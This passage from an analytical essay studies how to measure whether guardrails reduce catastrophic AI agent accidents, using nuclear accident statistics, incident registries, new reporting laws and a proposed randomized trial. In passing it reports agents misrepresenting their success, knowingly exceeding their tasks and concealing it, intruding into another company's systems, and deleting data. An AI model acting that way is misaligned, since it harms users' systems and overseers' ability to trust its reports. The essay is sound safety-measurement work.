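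The median cost of accidents above $20 million also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million after. But the most expensive accidents made up a larger share of the total cost. Costs after 1980 follow a power law with an exponent (α) of about 0.55, while earlier accidents became exponentially rarer as cost increased. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the damage in the database.

The next table gives the share of accidents costing more than $20 million that would exceed higher thresholds, using the fitted power law for the later period and an exponential curve with the reported median for the earlier one.

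| Cost | Before 1980 | After 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | 81% | 41% |
| More than $1 billion | 8% | 12% |
| More than $10 billion | Practically none | 3% |

Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety and control may have suppressed moderate accidents while making extreme ones more frequent or larger. Carreras and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated power grid.

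However, the nuclear data can't support that conclusion. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that the industry probably reported more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median even if plants became no safer. They also relied on published sources, including English-language press coverage. These sources are likely to miss many moderate accidents outside English-speaking countries but not accidents as large as Chernobyl, so the largest accidents may make up too large a share of the record.

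The data are also too sparse to show whether extreme accidents became more common. The comparison uses 44 accidents before 1980 and 59 after. Under the fitted power law, about 1.8% of accidents cost at least as much as Chernobyl, roughly $30 billion. If that law had already applied before 1980, the chance of no such accident among the 44 would have been 0.982^44, or about 45%. The absence of one before 1980 is therefore weak evidence that such accidents were less likely then.

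It's also hard to see how the reforms could have made the largest accidents worse. Chernobyl happened in the Soviet Union, in a different type of reactor from the one at Three Mile Island. An earthquake and tsunami triggered the Fukushima accident. In the grid model, preventing small failures removes the reason to strengthen the lines, but Wheatley and colleagues do not identify a similar mechanism for reactors.

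Some nuclear experts object to any such statistics because the industry changes its plants after each accident, so the next accident happens in a different kind of system. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same difficulty and still find stable patterns. They also point out that studies of past accidents have almost always found more risk than the industry's own calculations, which often leave out external events and underestimate cascades. The precursor scores rely on the same kind of calculation.

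The radiation data are another reason to treat the largest accidents separately. Wheatley and colleagues use a scale on which each step means ten times as much radiation released. Accidents up to level 5 follow a power law, but the only four above it, Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, all lie between 7 and 8. The researchers call such outliers "dragon-kings" and suggest that beyond some point an accident becomes uncontrollable as one failure leads to others.

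A statistical test supports the separate group (p = 0.04), but it uses only 15 accidents. The evidence is weaker for costs (p-values around 0.1). *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings, although it notes that the shape of the data weakens its tests.

If the pattern is real, stopping an accident before it passes level 5 would prevent far more radiation from being released than the record of smaller accidents suggests. The pattern would not support the idea that the reforms made disasters worse, because two of the four largest releases happened before the reforms, at Kyshtym in 1957 and in the Three Mile Island accident that prompted them.

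## Incident records and trials that could measure the effect

Wheatley and colleagues could divide the number of nuclear accidents by the number of reactors in operation. Nobody outside the companies that run AI agents can calculate even a simple rate like this for agents, because the public records list accidents but not how many tasks agents completed, what authority they had or what their guardrails stopped.

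### What the existing records hold

*The Agent Incident Registry* has 487 records, but only 92 describe failures without an attacker. In 38 of these, the agent ran on a generative AI model and took the harmful step itself, which is the closest the registry comes to a count of agents' mistakes. Most of the other 54 appear to involve physical machines such as robots.

Real harm followed in 34 of the 38 cases, so the registry contains only four near misses of this kind. The true number is probably far higher, since few people publish accounts of near misses, such as a deletion that failed because a password had expired.

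Information about guardrails is also scarce. The sources for 390 of the 487 records do not mention how any control performed. The registry has no data on agents' access to tools for any record, and too little on authority, reversibility or financial loss to analyse. People rarely report a guardrail that worked. The registry's compilers work for a company that sells agent-security products and would benefit from showing that controls help, but they rule out using their data to estimate the effect of controls.

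Harm rates in incident records can be misleading. Among records in which a generative agent acted, real harm occurred in 2 of 25 cases (8%) where the agent needed approval and in 32 of 59 (54%) where it was fully autonomous. This difference is not strong evidence for approval prompts, because 23 of the 25 approval cases are weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, usually before anyone was harmed. The other two came from actual use, and harm occurred in both.

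*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) presents a larger collection, drawn from 16,586 issues about 13 AI models and coding tools that users had filed on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. AI models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures in ordinary use. Of these, 170 involved data loss. More than 65% happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems.

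Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical, but their scale measures damage to a single project. Their examples of the highest level are the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code and $2,400 in wasted cloud spending. A $1 billion loss would get the same rating as that cloud bill, though it is more than 400,000 times as large. The cloud case also shows how slow detection can be, because the owner took six months to notice that an agent had set up an oversized database.

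The 547 failures also can't be converted into a failure rate. Dividing them by the 16,586 issues gives the share of issues that concern safety, which depends on how many other issues people report.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation organisation METR, covers 44 incidents. METR took 18 from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. It scores each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it concealed, but not by the damage done. The incidents are deliberate violations of users' intentions, so they are not mistakes in the sense used here.

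Existing records also contain errors. When Wang and colleagues compared 253 incidents with the most detailed sources available, they confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually because a number, a date or a model's name was wrong. They could not confirm seven, and the sources contradicted two. One of the two was the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show, which was attributed to an AI agent in a headline, but which the broadcaster investigated and attributed to human error. This appears to be the television accident listed in the first section.

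Automatic labelling can add errors. For example, the OECD entry on PocketOS lists real estate among the affected industries, although the company serves car-rental firms.

Starting from a complete set of sessions avoids some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. The study could calculate this rate because it also counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The rate measures agents' behaviour rather than the resulting damage, but researchers could use the same approach for accidents.

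### What a useful record would contain

Measuring the effect of guardrails requires data on ordinary operation as well as on accidents.

| What to record | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Tasks run | Accident rates and their change over time |
| Authority held, such as passwords and spending limits | A measure of exposure |
| Guardrails installed, and whether they were on | Telling a missing guardrail from one that failed |
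| Actions blocked, and how many were safe | Counts of successes and false blocks |
| Near misses, with the barriers that remained | An estimate of how close each came to disaster |
| First fault, including faults that no agent caused | An estimate of coverage |
| Systems that failed next, in order | An estimate of spread |
| Time to detection and to recovery | A test of containment and backups |

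Even the well-documented PocketOS deletion lacks several of these entries. Crane does not say what the approval setting was, and nobody has published how many tasks similar agents completed with equally powerful tokens.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give these to investigators on request. It divides the possible causes of an incident into features of the AI system, circumstances such as the inputs it received, and errors of understanding, such as misreading a request. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active and to rerun the models from the incident in similar situations. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so companies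 could investigate only a few incidents this way.

Better accident reports would still not provide an accident rate. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation safety and states that its reports cannot show how often events occur or whether they are becoming more common. Aviation researchers can get the number of flights elsewhere. For agents, companies would have to publish the number of tasks their agents perform, or at least the number of accidents per million tasks at each level of authority.

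### What the new laws will collect

Governments have begun to require incident reports, but mainly for more severe or specialised events.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |
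| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and critical infrastructure | December 2027 at the earliest |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The report need not include the number of tasks, the guardrails in place or the systems affected. The duty to report falls on the model's developer, so a bank whose agent caused damage would not have to report it.

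Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the threshold was too high for the law to cover an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into another company's systems. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the same definition of an incident applies to their reports.

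Outside researchers will see only part of what California collects, because the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 1, 2027, the state's emergency office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The summary could show whether reports are becoming more common, but probably not whether companies with a certain guardrail had fewer incidents.

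New York's law also focuses on the developers of the most powerful models. Its sponsor built it on California's law, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Article 73 covers serious harm to property as well as deaths, serious harm to health and disruption of critical infrastructure, but only for systems that the EU classifies as high-risk, which ordinary coding agents usually are not. A separate EU rule requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which could cover some accidents that Article 73 does not.

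These laws could still change. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* reports that the company has also urged Congress to adopt national rules on incident reporting, though Congress had passed no federal framework by September 2026. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California implements its law to matter elsewhere. Adding questions about guardrails, spread and recovery time to the form would therefore be useful beyond California. But the state would also need reports from the companies that use agents, and reports of much smaller accidents.

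### How many tasks a comparison needs

A clean record provides less reassurance than it may seem to. If each task independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After a million tasks without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be 3 in a million. If companies ran a billion similar tasks a year, that rate would mean 3,000 catastrophes a year.

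Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explained why this is a serious problem for aircraft software, which may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 computers. They also argued that running several separately written versions of a program does not solve the problem, because engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, which would take just as much testing.

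Littlewood and Strigini (1993) put the same limit another way in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose someone begins with no idea of a system's failure rate and then observes it for time t without a failure. Under a standard assumption about that initial ignorance, the chance that it runs for a further time s without failing is

t / (t + s)

After one good year, the chance of another is 1/2, and the chance of nine more is 1/10. A stronger prediction needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

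Comparing two groups of agents requires actual accidents. Suppose both groups run the same number of tasks and a guardrail halves the accident rate in one of them. Each accident then has a 1 in 3 chance of occurring in the guarded group, instead of 1 in 2 if the guardrail did nothing. For a test with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of accidents needed in both groups together is

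D = (1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(1/3 × 2/3))² / (1/2 − 1/3)² ≈ 68

The next table applies this calculation to guardrails of different strengths, assuming that one in a million unguarded tasks ends in an accident. The 27% reduction comes from the first section's example, in which a 90% effective guardrail covers 30% of the risk.

| Reduction in accidents | Accidents needed in both groups | Tasks needed in each group |
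|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 8 million |
| 50% | 68 | 45 million |
| 27% | 320 | 185 million |

A large company could run 45 million tasks in each group, but catastrophes are too rare for this method. If agents caused one catastrophe a year worldwide, and half of them received a guardrail that halved their risk, reaching 68 catastrophes would take about 90 years.

The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent. If one faulty software update makes agents at 50 companies delete the same kind of file, those 50 accidents provide roughly as much evidence as one. Accidents may also recur in the same set-up, since Wang and colleagues found that harm depended mostly on the set-up. A trial should therefore assign each whole account to one group, count only the first accident in each account, and treat accidents with a common trigger as one.

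### Estimating rare failures from common ones

Researchers can learn about a rare failure without waiting for it to happen if they can divide it into more common steps. Suppose a disaster happens only if an agent makes a dangerous mistake, the mistake reaches a live system and the damage spreads to other companies. If each step has a 1 in 100 chance once the previous one has happened, the disaster has a 1 in a million chance.

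Estimating the probability of one step to within about 20% takes around 2,500 tests, so all three steps take about 7,500. For the second and third steps, researchers can start each test by creating the previous fault themselves. Combining the three estimates gives the overall probability to within about 35%. Estimating it directly with the same precision would take more than 8 million tests.

The estimate depends on having the right list of steps, because it leaves out any disaster that follows a route nobody thought of. Each step must also be measured under the conditions that earlier steps create. A backup that works on a normal day may fail when a hundred customers need it at once.

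Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate differently in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each question in a test set, they estimate the probability of an undesirable response from a model. The highest of these probabilities increase predictably as the number of questions grows, so the researchers can forecast the worst cases in a much larger set. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

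This method could help estimate how often agents attempt something dangerous, but it assumes that future requests resemble those in the test. For agents, companies' systems matter as well as the requests, so the test would need a broad sample of real set-ups. Even then, it would forecast the initial mistakes rather than how far they spread.

### A feasible trial

A company that provides agents to many customers could combine these methods in a single study. In the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm was less common with auto mode, but users had chosen their own mode, so auto mode may not have caused the difference. In such a study, switching on a guardrail for a random half of accounts first would remove that uncertainty.

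Suppose a provider has 100,000 company accounts, each running 100 agent tasks a month, and wants to test an automatic check on destructive commands. These numbers are invented to illustrate the scale required.

1. **Random assignment.** The provider switches on the check for half of the accounts. The other half keep their existing protections, including delayed deletion, and get the check after a year.
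2. **Review of past actions.** At the end of each week, the provider applies the check to the other half's stored logs and notes what it would have blocked. This shows which accidents it covers without anyone watching a preventable deletion happen.
3. **Near misses.** Reviewers score each accident and near miss by its probability of leading to a loss above $10 million, as nuclear analysts do for core damage. They do not know which half an account belongs to.
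4. **Deliberate faults.** Engineers build test copies of a sample of customers' systems, including the software that depends on them. They introduce faults and count how many further systems fail, with matched copies that have no check.
5. **Exposure.** The provider tracks the number of tasks, the systems that agents can reach, their spending limits and their connections to other agents.

Each half of the trial runs 5 million tasks a month, so each would take nine months to reach the 45 million tasks needed to detect a halving of one-in-a-million accidents. Small accidents that happen once in 10,000 tasks would give a clear result within days, but the provider should continue the trial because the more serious accidents and the growth in exposure take longer to appear.

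The scores in the third step keep the small accidents from dominating the result. Since the scores depend on judgment, the deliberate faults should also test them. Before engineers introduce a fault, reviewers would predict how far it will spread. If faults they expect to stay local often reach other systems, the scores are too low.

The faults should include some that no agent caused, such as a slow server or a wrong network setting, because the check cannot prevent these and they show how much risk it leaves uncovered. Testers should also interrupt the agent itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes five points in a task at which they can stop an agent to see whether the work recovers. The hardest case is a stop after a command has taken effect but before the agent has recorded the result, because the agent may repeat the command when it restarts and, for example, make the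 same payment twice.

Measuring how faults spread takes surprisingly few of them. In the branching model, large cascades became far rarer when the average number of further faults each fault causes (m) fell from 0.9 to 0.8. A trial would need to observe about 1,300 faults in each group to detect that fall, or about 13,000 if a few faults cause most of the others. These totals can include both the faults engineers introduce and the faults that follow from them.

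The trial could miss small changes in spread that matter, because they are much harder to detect than large ones. In the power grid example, a rise in m from 0.8 to about 0.805 was enough to cancel the benefit of halving the initial failures. Detecting that rise would take about 500,000 faults in each group.

Measuring exposure requires recording how much authority agents have as well as how many tasks they do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving agents more authority in steps, separately for each kind of action. A provider that follows this advice can use those steps as a scale, recording, for example, when an account moves from letting agents suggest database changes to letting them make the changes. The provider should also keep a small random group, perhaps 5% of accounts, without the check for a second year, because customers may take that long to rely on it. If the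 check clearly helps in the first year, withholding it from this group would be hard to justify.

### Results for and against the claim

The provider should publish its criteria before the trial starts so that nobody can choose the most favourable measure afterwards. The thresholds in this table are judgments, but they make it possible for the claim to fail.

| Measure | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
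|---|---|---|
| Total score per account, relative to accounts without the check | At most 0.5, and the 95% interval lies below 1 | The 95% interval lies above 0.8 |
| Share of the unguarded accounts' score that began with actions the check would have blocked | Above 70% | Below 30% |
| Spread of deliberate faults after a year | No higher with the check | Clearly higher with the check |
| Score from failures the check itself caused | Less than a tenth of the score it removed | More than half of the score it removed |

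The first measure matters most because it includes all four terms of the formula. It uses the score per account rather than per task, so it also captures growth in exposure. If the score per task halves but customers run twice as many tasks, the score per account stays the same and the claim fails. The other measures help explain the result. For example, an unchanged score with high coverage would suggest that the check missed the dangerous cases or that customers gave their agents more to do.

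Results between these thresholds would be inconclusive. This is likely for the first measure, because a few severe near misses could make up most of the score, as two events did for US nuclear plants. Several providers could run the same trial and pool their results to narrow the uncertainty.

If a guardrail halved the number of small accidents but left the total score unchanged, that would count against the claim, even though customers would have good reason to keep it. Conversely, a guardrail might prevent few accidents but stop the ones that would have spread furthest, and a count of incidents would not show its value.

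The trial can also be misleading if the two halves affect each other. If an unguarded agent corrupts data that a guarded account uses, the damage appears in the guarded half. Reviewers should assign each accident to the account where it began. All of a customer's accounts should be in the same half, because a team that sees the check working in one account may give its agents more authority in another.

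Even a clear result would apply directly only to losses of around $10 million. Extending it to losses of $1 billion requires assuming that the largest failures spread the same way as smaller ones. The nuclear data give some reason to doubt this, because the four largest radiation releases do not fit the pattern of the rest. A provider also cannot observe a cascade that passes through companies it does not serve.

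A fault in the check itself is hard to study by random assignment, because it could affect all 50,000 guarded accounts at once. That would count as a single event, and a year might pass without one. Engineers would have to stage the fault in the test copies, once with the check approving everything and once with it blocking everything, and measure how far the damage spreads before anyone notices.
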